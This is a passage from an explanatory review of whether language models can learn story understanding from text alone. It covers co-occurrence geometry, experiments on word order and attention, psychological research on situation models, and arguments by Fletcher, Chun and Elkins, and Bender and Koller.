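The most detailed evidence that pair counts still have an influence comes from the shapes that related words' vectors form. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* starts from the observation that, in English Wikipedia, how often two months occur near each other, compared with chance, depends almost entirely on the interval between them. The figure for January and February is similar to the figure for June and July. The interval wraps around the year, so December is as close to January as it is to November.

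This regularity is enough to predict a circle. Four seasons show why. Suppose that the table of co-occurrence scores gives each season 1 with itself, 0.4 with its neighbours and 0.1 with the opposite season:

| | winter | spring | summer | autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| winter | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| spring | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| summer | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| autumn | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |

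Each row is the row above it, shifted one place to the right. The patterns (eigenmodes) of any such table are waves. A constant pattern has the eigenvalue 1 + 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 1.9. A pattern that rises and falls once a year has the eigenvalue 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, and there are two of these, a quarter of a year apart. A pattern that alternates from season to season has the eigenvalue 1 − 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.4 = 0.3. Multiplying each pattern by the square root of its eigenvalue, as word2vec in effect does, gives every season a vector of four numbers, shown here as a column:

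| Eigenvalue | winter | spring | summer | autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.67 | 0 | −0.67 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | −0.67 |
| 0.3 | 0.27 | −0.27 | 0.27 | −0.27 |

The first row is the same for every season, so it does not distinguish them. The two middle rows place the seasons on a circle in calendar order. In general, n evenly spaced words lie on a circle of radius √(2λ/n), where λ is the shared eigenvalue of the once-a-year pair. Here n is 4 and λ is 0.9, so the radius is √(2 × 0.9 / 4) = 0.67. A model with only three numbers per word would drop the last row and keep the circle.

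Four points cannot distinguish a circle from a square, but the researchers found the predicted circle with all twelve months. They also treated dates such as "January 1" as single words, and the 365 dates followed the predicted curves. Faster waves bend the circle in further dimensions, which gives the months a saddle shape. Years from 1700 to 2020 form an open curve because the last year does not lead back to the first. The curve has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia covers the wars so heavily that those years do not fit the pattern of the years around them.

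The researchers gave Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, prompts of the form "The month of the year is January" and found that its activations at the month also form a circle. The static embedding of "May" lies off the circle because "may" is also a common verb. In Gemma, "May" also lies off the circle when the month is the whole prompt, but with the full sentence as context, the distortion fades from layer to layer.

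The mathematics covers only word embeddings. For Gemma, the only evidence is that the shapes match, so its circle may have come from the same statistics or from something else. The circle also contains only a limited kind of knowledge about time. It reflects the order of the months, which is the same in every text, whereas a reader of a novel has to work out the order of particular events, such as a wedding and a funeral. The colour wheel that models form from colour words relates those words to each other. The paper calls this a kind of "perceptual grounding", but referential grounding would require a link to colours themselves.

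### Why the circle is hard to remove

The circle does not come only from sentences that mention two months. The researchers set every month–month entry in the co-occurrence table to the value expected by chance, and the months still formed a circle in the right order, using 1,000 numbers per word and a vocabulary of 25,000. The paper's abstract describes this test as removing all sentences that mention two months, but the experiment left the text unchanged.

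Their explanation is that the time of year affects many other words. "Ski" appears more often in text about winter, and "beach" in text about summer. Time of year is then a latent variable, something that no column of the table records but that influences many of the entries. In their model, word i has a favourite time of year, tᵢ, and its probability at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i) × [1 + g(t − tᵢ)]

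where g is highest at the word's favourite time and averages zero over the year. If two words occur independently once the time is fixed, averaging over the year gives

P(i, j) = P(i) × P(j) × [1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)]

where K depends only on how far apart their favourite times are. December and January both occur with "ski", so their vectors end up close together even if the table says nothing about the two months as a pair.

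The eigenvalues of the seasonal patterns grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while the twelve months account for only 144 entries in the table. With enough seasonal words, changing those entries barely affects the strongest patterns. In the simplest version of the theory, though, vectors long enough to reproduce the whole table would also reproduce the altered entries, and the circle would disappear.

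The researchers tested the explanation by building embeddings from the months and a small set of other words. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the circle, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. Deleting the sentences that state an association from training text may therefore do little to remove it if hundreds of other words still imply it.

### Hierarchies

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* applies similar reasoning to categories. WordNet, a database of English words, arranges nouns in a hierarchy where a bird is a kind of animal and an animal is a kind of organism. The paper finds that words closer together in this hierarchy occur together more often. For example, "tree" occurs with "plant" more often than with "organism".

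For a small tree of organisms, the average co-occurrence score of two words is about 1.967 × exp(−1.235 × distance), where distance is the number of steps between them. For a tree with "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, and "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish" at the bottom, the formula gives the strongest pattern, shared by all seven words, an eigenvalue of 3.5. The pattern that separates plants from animals has an eigenvalue of 2.7, and the patterns that separate flowers from trees and birds from fish each have an eigenvalue of 1.8. Broad distinctions are therefore stronger than fine ones, and a model with short vectors would keep the broad ones first.

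The researchers compared these predictions with thousands of small trees taken from WordNet. Both word2vec vectors and the output vectors of Google's Gemma 2B matched the predictions far better than they did after random relabelling. Earlier work found that the difference between a category and its parent, such as "bird" minus "animal", is roughly at right angles to the parent, and explained this by how useful the arrangement would be to a model. Co-occurrence alone produces nearly the same angles, so the arrangement is not evidence of a special mechanism for handling categories.

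Output vectors do not change with the text, and the researchers left out ambiguous words. Their result therefore applies to the model's stored vocabulary, not to how a sentence changes the vector for an ambiguous word like "bank".

### Contexts that never repeat

Counting word pairs works because different words share neighbours. But a long passage almost never occurs twice, so a model usually sees each long context with only one next word. In theory, enough training on such data should push the final vectors for different next words equally far apart, which would erase any similarity between them. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) asked why language models nevertheless learn that "Mary broke the" should be followed by a word for a rigid, inanimate object.

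They trained small transformers on artificial languages. In the simplest, each of 800 inputs consisted of a unique number, a shade such as dark red and a shape such as small circle. The correct output was one of eight labels, such as RED_CIRCLE, and nothing in the labels indicated that RED_CIRCLE and RED_SQUARE had anything in common. Even so, the models grouped the inputs by colour and shape early in training. After thousands more passes through the same data, the grouping faded and the labels moved towards being equally far apart. Two more complex languages gave broadly similar results, although some of the grouping survived in the one with nested phrases.

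This is closer to co-occurrence than it may seem, because parts of the inputs repeat even though whole inputs never do. The phrase "dark red", for instance, precedes RED_CIRCLE in some examples and RED_SQUARE in others. A much simpler model that ignores word order showed the same rise and fall, so the pattern requires neither attention nor multiple layers. The fading may not apply to large language models, which usually see most of their training text only about once.

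### What the 98% measures

The shapes that word vectors form do not show how much counts of word pairs matter for prediction. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined predictions directly and found that three simple quantities explain up to 98% of the variance in language models' behavior "at the word level". This figure describes something much narrower than language model behavior as a whole.

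They took tens of thousands of words from web sentences that were not in the models' training data, and recorded the logarithm of the probability that each model gave to the word that actually came next. Then they predicted this number with a weighted sum of

- the word's overall frequency,
- its 5-gram probability, meaning how often it follows the four words before it, and
- the cosine between its static embedding and the average embedding of the words in its context.

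They repeated this for 1,418 copies of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, saved at different stages of training. The fit was best early in training, when the models had learned which words are common and little else. At the peak, the three quantities explained between 86% and 98% of the variance, depending on the model. The fit then fell sharply before levelling off or declining more slowly, but the three quantities still explained more than half of the variance at the end of training, even in the largest models.

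This variance also comes mostly from whether a word is common or rare. If one word is 10,000 times as frequent as another, the logarithms of their probabilities differ by about 9.2. If a model identifies which of two characters is speaking and raises the probability of the right name from 0.5 to 0.9, the logarithm changes by only 0.6. A model could therefore gain or lose the ability to follow a story with little effect on the total.

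Any good predictor of English, including a person, would give high probabilities to common words and familiar phrases, so a good fit does not show that a model uses these three quantities to make its predictions. The 5-gram probability also depends on the order of the five words, so part of what the three quantities explain goes beyond the co-occurrence of unordered word pairs.

The remainder might include sequences longer than five words, similarities that static embeddings miss, and patterns that a model picks up from its input. Michaelov and colleagues suspect that larger models use more complex cues late in training, because that is when their fit falls most and when they outperform smaller models on standard tests. The remainder would include both tracking who did what and recalling a memorised ten-word phrase, so separating the two requires tests designed to do so.

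### Shuffled words

Researchers have also tested the importance of word order more directly, by scrambling it. In 2021 Koustuv Sinha and colleagues pretrained models on sentences with their words in random order. After further training on standard language tasks, these models did almost as well as models pretrained on normal text. Many people have since used the experiment to argue that language models succeed mainly through co-occurrence. *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (2026) lists two other papers from 2021 with similar findings, but also a 2020 study by Allyson Ettinger in which scrambling a sentence made a model worse at filling in a missing word.

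Mostafa Abdou and colleagues replied in 2022 that the models trained on shuffled text still contained information about normal word order. This was partly because Sinha's team had shuffled whole words before splitting them into tokens, so the pieces of each word stayed together and in order. Abdou's team also found tasks on which these models did badly. The original result therefore reflected the tests at least as much as the models, since some tests can be passed without using word order. For example, a film review that contains "dreadful" and "boring" is probably negative in any order.

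*What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) later tested different degrees of disruption by moving blocks of words around and comparing each text's average vector before and after. For contextual embeddings from Google's T5 model, the cosine similarity was 0.906 when blocks of eight words stayed intact and 0.729 when every word moved separately. T5's starting vectors stayed near 0.90 throughout, so the sensitivity to order came from the layers, as the transformer's design would suggest. GPT-2's average vectors changed less, but averaging may hide changes at individual positions.

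Mahajan and colleagues also jumbled the words in their sentences. This moved a word's vector by 43° to 57° in Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and OLMo, but by less than 18° in two older and smaller models. The figures for the large models overstate the effect of word order, because these models process text from left to right, so jumbling a whole sentence also changes which words come before the one being measured.

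Models also depend on local order when they restore scrambled expressions, evidently even when they know what the expressions mean. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) tested models on this task. For expressions they could explain well in the normal order, they succeeded 18% of the time when no neighbouring pair was intact, 29% with one intact pair and 40% with two.

Some tasks still need hardly any word order. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) shuffled the words in written-out reasoning about problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, and had models extract the answers. Models scored between 62% and 90% with shuffled words, but between 0% and 3% when random words replaced the originals. A model with only pretraining did about as well as its instruction-tuned version. However, finished reasoning often contains the answer, so a model may be able to find it without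 following the argument. The result is weak evidence about how models produce such reasoning.

### Replacing attention with its average

In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) changed the model instead of shuffling the text. They measured the average attention from each common token to each other token over 1.5 to 2 million tokens of text. They call this average a mean field, a term from physics for replacing many individual interactions with their average.

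They first tested whether average attention could predict each token's average vector at every layer. They started from the model's input vectors and replaced the attention in each layer with its average. In one comparison, they replaced it with simple co-occurrence counts, and in another, they ran each token through the model with no surrounding text. The table gives the mean cosine between predicted and actual vectors, after subtracting the component all the vectors share.

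| Model | No context | Co-occurrence | Average attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.797 | 0.834 | 0.907 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.686 | 0.724 | 0.830 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.521 | 0.258 | 0.816 |

The low co-occurrence figure for Qwen comes from a numerical problem in the first layer. The figures for the other two models are high partly because the prediction already does well with no context. Co-occurrence provides only about a third of the improvement from no context to average attention in GPT-2, and about a quarter in Gemma. All these figures also concern averages, and the average vector for "bank" mixes the river and lender senses, although hardly any sentence uses the word in both.

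The second experiment tested predictions on real text. The researchers used copies of three Pythia models, with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters, saved at 19 points in training. For the 1,000 most common tokens, which make up about 65% of the text, they replaced the output of every attention head with an estimate that is based on average attention to the tokens present and ignores their order.

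For roughly the first 100 training steps, the replacement made almost no difference to prediction, even though the typical probability the models gave to the correct next token rose about twentyfold in that time. Everything attention contributed to that improvement could therefore come from which words were present. Soon after step 128, the replacement began to make predictions worse, and this effect grew quickly over the period when induction heads form. The timing was the same in all three models, although the largest was 75 times the size of the smallest.

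By the end of training, larger models predicted text better than smaller ones, but with the replacement in place, all three did about equally badly. The larger models' advantage therefore came almost entirely from computation that depends on the particular text. Adler and colleagues found that this computation includes handling syntax and position as well as copying earlier patterns. Its growth therefore shows that models go beyond average word association, but not that they follow events.

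## What human readers build when they follow a story

Step 3 of the argument is that people understand a text through a model of the events it describes. Psychologists have tested this idea since the early 1970s. There is good evidence that readers build such models, but also that association helps shape them and that people sometimes read without building much of a model. The contrast with language models is therefore less sharp than the argument implies.

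### Memory for the situation

In 1983 Teun van Dijk and Walter Kintsch distinguished three things a reader can take from a text: its exact wording, the ideas its sentences state, and the situation it describes. They called a reader's representation of the situation a situation model. *Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory* (Zwaan and Radvansky, 1998) defines situation models as "integrated mental representations of a described state of affairs".

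Kintsch and van Dijk proposed a simpler theory in 1978, in which readers take in a few ideas at a time and connect those that mention the same person or thing (Steiner, 2011, *Individual differences in updating information during reading*). Zwaan and Radvansky quote a text that shows why such connections are not enough. In it, two Danish fishmongers come to blows. One, Anders, has a cousin in prison and is twice the cousin's age. Anders was living in Italy when "he" was first convicted, and his wife, who has lost her bathing cap, has double-parked her car. Each sentence mentions something from the one before, but together they do not describe a situation.

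In 1972 John Bransford and colleagues played people sentences such as "Three turtles rested on a floating log, and a fish swam beneath them." On a later test, many listeners wrongly recognized a version in which the fish swam "beneath it". They rarely made this mistake if the turtles had rested beside the log. Only one pronoun changes in either case, but a fish that swims under turtles on a log must also swim under the log. The listeners apparently remembered the layout better than the words. This result may not be robust. The only replication in FORRT's *Sentence memory*, part of an online record of repeated studies, is a 2025 Bulgarian experiment that did not find the effect, and FORRT classes its outcome as uninformative.

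Zwaan and Radvansky describe other experiments with similar implications. In one from 1987, people read that John either put on or took off his sweatshirt before going jogging. Two sentences later, they took longer to recognize the word "sweatshirt" if he had taken it off, although the word was equally far back in both versions. In another, from 1995, how quickly people read out the last word of a sentence depended on how well the word fitted the situation, not only on its associations with earlier words.

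People seem to use the same skill to follow stories without words. College students who were good at understanding written stories were usually also good at understanding stories told in pictures, with a correlation of 0.82. General intelligence could explain part of that correlation, but knowledge of which words go together could hardly explain all of it. The review *From Words to Worlds* describes how researchers have since applied situation models to films, comics and everyday events.

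### The five dimensions

*The Construction of Situation Models in Narrative Comprehension* (1995) proposes that readers connect events along five dimensions. Zwaan and Radvansky illustrate this with a story about Peter, who takes the elevator to the fifth floor to find out whether his professor liked a draft. He knocks on the office door, and the professor looks up from his work.

| Dimension | What a reader works out |
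|---|---|
| Time | The events happened in the past, one after another |
| Space | Peter is inside a building, on the fifth floor |
| Cause | The professor looks up because Peter knocked |
| Goals | Peter went upstairs to hear about his draft |
| Protagonist | "He" is Peter, who is probably a student |

The story never mentions that Peter is a student or that the knock made the professor look up. Readers supply both from general knowledge.

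In Zwaan and Radvansky's account, a reader builds a small model of each clause and links it to a larger model of the story so far. The more dimensions a new event shares with the relevant parts of the larger model, the easier it is to link. For time, the relevant part is the most recent event, and for goals, it is any goal a character has not yet reached. If Peter stops to chat with another student on his way to the office, the reader keeps his errand in mind until he gets there. By contrast, what falls inside a fixed window of neighbouring words depends on distance in the text.

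### Situation models and scripts

A script is a person's knowledge of how a familiar kind of event usually goes. Roger Schank and Robert Abelson published the best-known example, the restaurant script, in 1977. It includes the people and objects normally found in a restaurant and the usual sequence of ordering, eating and paying. A situation model represents one particular visit, such as lunch with a friend at Chez Pierre on October 14, 1997. Readers use scripts to fill in what a text leaves out, but a script alone does not include the details of a particular visit, such as the friend leaving without paying.

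The distinction bears on step 2, which denies that word association yields the course of events. In 2008 Nathanael Chambers and Dan Jurafsky extracted script-like sequences from news text. They paired verbs that shared a participant and scored the pairs by PMI. "Arrest" and "charge" can form such a pair, because prosecutors often charge a suspect whom the police have arrested. Liu, Joshi and Dawson (2026), in *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding*, trace this work back to Schank and Abelson. Co-occurrence can evidently supply part of a script, but Chambers and Jurafsky also needed other programs to work out which expressions referred to the same person and which event came first. Their method also recovered what usually happens rather than what happened in any one story.

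### Passages that make no sense without a topic

In 1972, Bransford and Marcia Johnson tested whether people can understand a passage from its words alone. InThinking's *Bransford and Johnson (1972)* reproduces one of their passages, which describes a procedure in deliberately vague terms. It begins with arranging "things into different groups" and warns against doing too many at once. All 52 participants heard the same recording. One group was told beforehand that the topic was washing clothes, one was told afterwards, and one was never told. Knowing the topic improved recall only for people who learned it before listening. They recalled an average of 5.8 out of 18 ideas, compared with 2.7 for those told afterwards and 2.8 for those never told.

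Another passage mentioned balloons, a wire, a closed window and a man whose voice would not carry. A picture explained it by showing a man serenading a woman in a tall building, with balloons holding a loudspeaker up to her window. According to Nail IB's *The Power of Context in Text Comprehension Bransford & Johnson's Study*, people who saw the picture first recalled 8.0 ideas, while the other four groups recalled between 3.6 and 4.0. One of those groups had heard the passage twice. Another had seen a picture of the same objects in a different arrangement. That picture should have brought the same words to mind, but it didn't help, which is strong evidence that people needed to know how the objects were related.

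The laundry passage supports step 3 less directly. It has no characters and describes no particular load of washing, so the topic supplied a script. The passage is also unusually vague, whereas an ordinary text about laundry would contain many words that reveal the topic. But background knowledge also matters for ordinary texts. In a 1989 study, third-graders who knew a lot about soccer recalled 54% of the ideas in a text about a match, while seventh-graders who knew little recalled 42%.

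### The vegetarian who orders a cheeseburger

In 1993 Albrecht and O'Brien tested whether readers notice when a character acts against a trait mentioned much earlier. In the example that Steiner reproduces, Mary waits for a friend in a restaurant. In one version she has been a strict vegetarian for ten years and refuses fried food. In another she loves junk food and eats at McDonald's at least three times a week. After six sentences about her friend's arrival and their conversation, Mary orders a cheeseburger and fries.

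People read that last sentence more slowly if Mary was a vegetarian. The sentence fits the one before it, in which the two friends are deciding what to have, so a reader who connected only neighbouring sentences would have no reason to slow down. De Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2025), who gave similar stories to language models in *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, note that multiple studies of human readers have replicated the results.

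Association could also explain the slower reading. "Cheeseburger" fits badly with "vegetarian", "cauliflower" and "health food", whoever those words describe. In 1998 O'Brien and colleagues separated the two explanations with a version in which Mary remembers her friend telling people, as a joke, that Mary was a vegetarian. This version contains nearly all the same words about vegetarian food, but Mary is not a vegetarian. People should have read about the cheeseburger as fast as when Mary loved junk food if only the situation mattered, or as slowly as when she really was a vegetarian if only the words did. They read it more slowly than in the junk food version but faster than in the vegetarian one.

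O'Brien and Jerome Myers explain this by resonance: each new sentence automatically reactivates anything in memory that shares enough features with it. They call the process "dumb" because it reactivates information whether or not it is still relevant. In a later experiment, a couple decided to keep an oak tree but had to cut it down after lightning struck it. Readers were still slower to accept that only a stump remained than when the couple had chosen to cut the tree down from the start.

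Zwaan and Carol Madden disputed this interpretation in 2004. They argued that O'Brien's passages were flawed, and with revised passages they found support for the view that readers go by the current situation. Other studies suggest that readers can overcome the old information when the text helps them. In 2005 Guéraud and colleagues found that the old information stopped slowing readers down if the story spent several sentences on how the character had changed. David Rapp and Panayiota Kendeou found that one sentence could be enough if it gave a reason. For example, if Albert's shoes are under a heap of dirty laundry, readers take him to be sloppy, but they can revise this when they learn that he moved in only yesterday. In Steiner's experiments, skilled readers used such reasons, but the outdated trait still slowed less skilled readers.

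### Causes and recall

Causes also affect what people remember. In 1985 Tom Trabasso and Paul van den Broek mapped the causal links between the events in stories. People were more likely to recall an event, and to judge it important, if it had many links to other events.

To draw such a map, researchers need a rule for what counts as a link. *Different kinds of causality in event cognition* (Parra and Radvansky, 2026) uses four criteria from van den Broek. The cause must come first, still be in effect when the second event happens, and be at least partly necessary and at least partly sufficient for it. In one of the paper's stories, Chelsea sets out cat food and her cat comes in through the cat door. The food came first, it was rattling into the bowl when the cat set off, the cat would not have come without it, and the sound was enough to bring the cat in.

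Parra and Radvansky reanalyzed an experiment in which students read short stories and then wrote down everything they could remember. Each sentence had between 0 and 11 causal links, with an average of 3.2. In this experiment and in studies of novels, recall depended much more on how many consequences an event had than on how many causes it had. They think this is because reading about a consequence brings the earlier event to mind and strengthens the memory of it.

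Causally linked events also tend to involve the same people and things, so similarity in meaning might explain some of the effect. *Predicting memory from the network structure of naturalistic events* (Lee and Chen, 2022) measured both causal links and similarity. Fifteen people watched ten short films and then described them from memory. Independent coders judged which events had caused which. A program measured similarity by turning written descriptions of the events into embeddings and calculating the cosines between them.

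An event's causal links correlated at 0.29 with how many people recalled it, and its similarity to other events correlated at 0.20. Each measure still predicted recall when the analysis controlled for the other, with a weight of 0.38 for causes and 0.17 for similarity. In a second experiment with 393 people and new films, the weights were 0.44 and 0.17. *Interactive narratives reveal the personalizing effect of agency on episodic memory* (2026) also found that both measures predicted recall. Causes therefore seem to matter more, but related content has an effect of its own. Neither explains much of the variation in recall between events, since even the larger correlation, 0.29, accounts for only about 8% of it.

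People also tend to summarize longer narratives instead of retaining the precise details, according to evidence cited in *Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026).

### Herman's elements and Winston's program

Scholars of literature have asked what makes a text a story. They distinguish the events in the order they happened from the way a text presents them, which may start with a funeral and end with an earlier wedding. A reader has to work out from the text what happened and in what order.

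David Herman's 2009 definition of narrative has four elements. A narrative belongs to a particular occasion of telling, which Liu and colleagues call its situatedness. It presents a structured sequence of particular events. Those events disrupt a storyworld, the imagined or real world in which the human or human-like characters live. Finally, it conveys what it is like to live through them. Later tests of language models mostly use the agents, the sequence of events and the storyworld from this definition.

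Patrick Winston, a computer scientist at MIT, proposed the strong story hypothesis in 2011. It holds that the ability to tell, understand and recombine stories is what separates human intelligence from that of other primates. To explore the hypothesis, his group built a program called Genesis, which read short summaries of plots such as *Macbeth* in simple English.

1. Translate each sentence into a formal description of who did what.
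2. Apply rules of common sense, such as that killing someone makes them dead and that an angry person may kill whoever angered them.
3. Connect the events into a network of causes.
4. Search the network for larger patterns. For revenge, the pattern is that one person harms another and this leads the second to harm the first.

Genesis could find revenge in *Macbeth* even if the summary did not contain the word, so it had a simple form of narrative grounding without learning from word statistics. But people had written its rules and simplified the plots, so its success does not show how a person or machine could acquire that knowledge from ordinary text. Its success also does not test Winston's claim about other primates.

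### Association, prediction and shallow reading

Step 3 is more defensible as a claim about what people can do, and often do when they read a story carefully, because it is too strong as a description of all reading.

Association can bring a word to readers' minds even when it does not fit the description they have read. In a 1991 study by O'Brien and Albrecht, a driver notices a terrible smell just before a small black animal with a white stripe down its back runs into the road. After reading this, people were quickest to say the word "skunk" aloud, but they also said "cat" faster than an unrelated word. Similarly, the word "koalas" makes eucalyptus leaves a more likely favourite food for Michael.

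Recordings of brain activity show that either word association or the story can have the stronger effect on the response to a word. The N400 is an electrical response that occurs about 400 milliseconds after a word and is larger when the word is hard to fit in. In 1983 Ira Fischler and colleagues found a larger N400 to "tree" in "A robin is not a tree" than to "bird" in "A robin is not a bird", although the first sentence is true and the second is false. In 2006 Mante Nieuwland and Jos van Berkum had people listen to a story about a peanut that sings because it has fallen in love. By the end, the N400 was larger when the peanut was described as "salted" than when it was described as "in love".

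People also read predictable words faster. Nathaniel Smith and Roger Levy showed in 2013 that each halving of a word's probability adds roughly the same amount to its reading time. They estimated the probabilities with a simple language model. So prediction is part of human reading too, although people may predict from the situation as well as from the words.

Even checking for errors can be superficial. Many people who know the Bible story answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Noah built the ark, but Moses is similar enough to him that they miss the error, which they would notice with a name such as Nixon. *Validation of illustrated texts* (2026) describes a theory that would explain this, in which readers check new information by simple pattern matching and may not fully analyze how its parts relate. Readers may also notice a problem late and do little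 about it. *What Can Eye Movements Tell Us about Higher Level Comprehension?* (2019) found that when a text referred back to something by the wrong name, signs of difficulty appeared only in later eye movements. Readers seldom looked back more than a line or two.

How much of a situation people represent also depends on their task and ability. Zwaan and Radvansky found no strong evidence that readers track where things are unless someone asks them to. When readers learn that Terry is unhappy with his dental health and phones the dentist, they normally use their knowledge that dentists require appointments to understand why he calls. In an experiment where people were proofreading, the sign that they used this knowledge disappeared. In another experiment, students translated French sentences in which a pronoun such as "elle" referred to a thing in the previous sentence. Fluent students correctly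 wrote "it" 90% of the time, but beginners wrote "he" or "she" 63% of the time, apparently because they translated one sentence at a time.

Much of what people read is not a story. A contract or a mathematical proof may have no characters and no events. Readers can still build a model of what such a text describes, but it need not be a model of who did what, when and why. Instructions are an intermediate case. In 1992, Arthur Glenberg and William Langston tested instructions for four-step procedures in which the middle two steps had to happen at the same time. The text could only describe those two steps one after the other. Readers usually remembered the procedure correctly when a picture showed the two steps side by side, but tended to remember the order of the sentences when the picture showed them in sequence.

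## Can text alone give a model story understanding? The arguments

Human readers come to a story after years of seeing things, handling them and dealing with other people. A language model may get only text in pretraining. Some writers have argued that no program could learn to follow stories from text alone, and others that enough text makes it possible. Many of these arguments are really about referential grounding, which the koala example showed to be separate from narrative grounding.

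Understanding a story is different from connecting its words to real things, as "Jack and the Beanstalk" shows. Jack steals a giant's harp, the giant chases him and Jack chops down the beanstalk. Neither character exists, so their names refer to nothing, but a child can explain why Jack hurries to chop it down. A camera system that correctly labelled the boy, the axe and the plant in a staged photograph would still miss the theft. However, the child knows about real axes and real anger, so the example does not show that anyone could learn to follow stories without any contact with the world.

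### Fletcher's argument from causes

In 2021 Angus Fletcher, a professor of story science at Ohio State University, published what he called a logical proof that computers will never read or write literature. He gave a popular version, in five steps, in the Nautilus article *Why Computers Will Never Write Good Novels*.

1. Literature depends on narrative, which consists of chains in which one thing leads to another. These chains make up the plot and the characters' motives, and they also produce the narrator's style and voice.
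2. Anyone who follows or invents such a chain has to be able to think "A causes Z".
3. Brains can think this because neurons pass signals in only one direction, so a connection from A to Z differs from one from Z to A.
4. Computers can only combine AND, OR and NOT. Their conclusions have the form "A equals Z", which means the same as "Z equals A". The closest they come to a cause is "if A, then Z", which expresses only a correlation.
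5. Computers therefore cannot reason about causes, and so they cannot read or write literature.

Fletcher illustrates the fourth step with a shopper called Bob. A computer may learn that people who buy a certain toothpaste also buy a certain toothbrush, but Bob buys the toothbrush because he wants clean teeth, not because he bought the toothpaste. Fletcher regards brains as machines of a different kind from computers, and he allows that some future technology other than the computer might handle narrative. He also accepts that the computer scientist Judea Pearl has developed a working calculus of causes, but says a computer could never run it without human brains performing some of its core functions.

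The first two steps are reasonable, at least for plots. As the research on recall showed, readers remember events partly by their causal links. The third step is much weaker. In *Can computers do narrative?*, Benzon (2022) lists the articles in the dispute and sides with neither party, because nobody yet understands well enough how neurons or computers handle narrative. But he has also objected to Fletcher that direction is not causation. Night reliably follows day, but day does not cause night. A one-way connection gives an order, and causation requires something more. A brain also doesn't need to activate its representation of a cause before that of the effect. A reader can learn of a funeral in chapter one and of the murder in chapter ten and still know that the murder led to the funeral.

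If one-way signals were enough, computers would qualify too, because their circuits carry signals from inputs to outputs. An AND gate outputs 0 for three of its four possible pairs of inputs, so nobody can tell from a 0 which pair produced it. A program can also store "the storm sank the ship" as an ordered pair, with the storm first, and treat it differently from the reverse. Winston's Genesis program, which ran on an ordinary computer, did something similar when it connected the events of *Macbeth* into a network of causes. In the fourth step, Fletcher confuses the logic of a machine's smallest parts with the limits of what its programs can represent.

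His point about correlation is harder to dismiss. Purchase records alone may not show why Bob bought the toothbrush, and next-token prediction also learns from records that others produced. But text differs from a sales ledger because people write down reasons. Novels, diaries and advice columns often describe someone doing one thing because they want another. A model trained on them could learn about causes from those descriptions, as people do for most of history and much of science.

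### The reply from Chun and Elkins

Jon Chun and Katherine Elkins answered Fletcher in the same journal in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. They concluded that literary ability in AI was "not too far off". Their experience came partly from fine-tuning GPT-2 and GPT-3 on the works of single authors. Elkins (2026) reports in *Can We Fall in Love with AI Fiction?* that this produced distinctive voices, complex metaphors and coherent themes, and that in their theatre experiments the dialogue and characters held together for a page or two.

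Fletcher also made testable predictions. He wrote that computers could not produce even the clumsiest fairy tale and that their output lacked coherent plots. Elkins describes a study by Rettberg and Wigers of 11,800 AI-written stories, most of which have the same plot. The main character lives in a small town or returns to one, and settles a minor conflict by rediscovering tradition and organising community events. These stories are monotonous, but they have a plot with a problem, a motive and an outcome. The models of 2026 also carry out long programming jobs that require them to work out why a program failed and plan a repair. Fletcher's claim that computers can neither plan nor produce a story is therefore false. They may still do these things differently from people, or lose track of a complicated plot.

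Elkins herself thinks long fiction is still difficult for current models, for reasons more specific than Fletcher's. A good plot has to be surprising as it unfolds and seem inevitable afterwards, whereas a model picks each token based on the text before it. A mystery may introduce the killer as an ordinary dinner guest, and after the murder the reader has to reassess the dinner. Elkins argues that attention cannot do this because a model sets its attention weights as it goes and does not revise them.

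This is only half right. A model that reads from left to right does not change the activations from the guest's first appearance, but it calculates new attention weights at every later token. When it reaches a sentence about the murder weapon, it can therefore give heavy weight to a dinner that received little or none in earlier sentences. A model can also write a plan first or revise a draft. Elkins does not expect the difficulties to be permanent, and attributes some of the sameness to safety training, instruction tuning and researchers' use of generic prompts in an ordinary chat window.

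### The octopus

A different argument concerns what text contains, so it applies to any machine that reads text. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) argues that a system trained only to predict form has no way to learn meaning. Form is the observable part of language, such as marks on a page. The paper defines meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents people use them to convey, and understanding as the process of getting from the expression to the intent.

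In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

Small talk goes well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B's own attempt went. The octopus has noticed that "coconut" and "rope" appear in the same contexts as "mango" and "nail", so it sends what B used to say about those: "Cool idea, great job!" This satisfies A only because A supplies the meaning. Then a bear attacks. A has sticks and begs for a way to make a weapon, but the octopus has nothing useful to say. GPT-2 generated "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it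 a similar plea.

Today's chatbots would do far better with the bear, but that does not refute the argument as its authors intended it. They say that the amount of text is irrelevant, because people keep forming new intents and no learner could memorise a reply to each. The argument depends on three assumptions:

- Meaning always involves a link to something outside language. Someone who agrees with Manning that connections between words already supply some meaning will reject this at the start.
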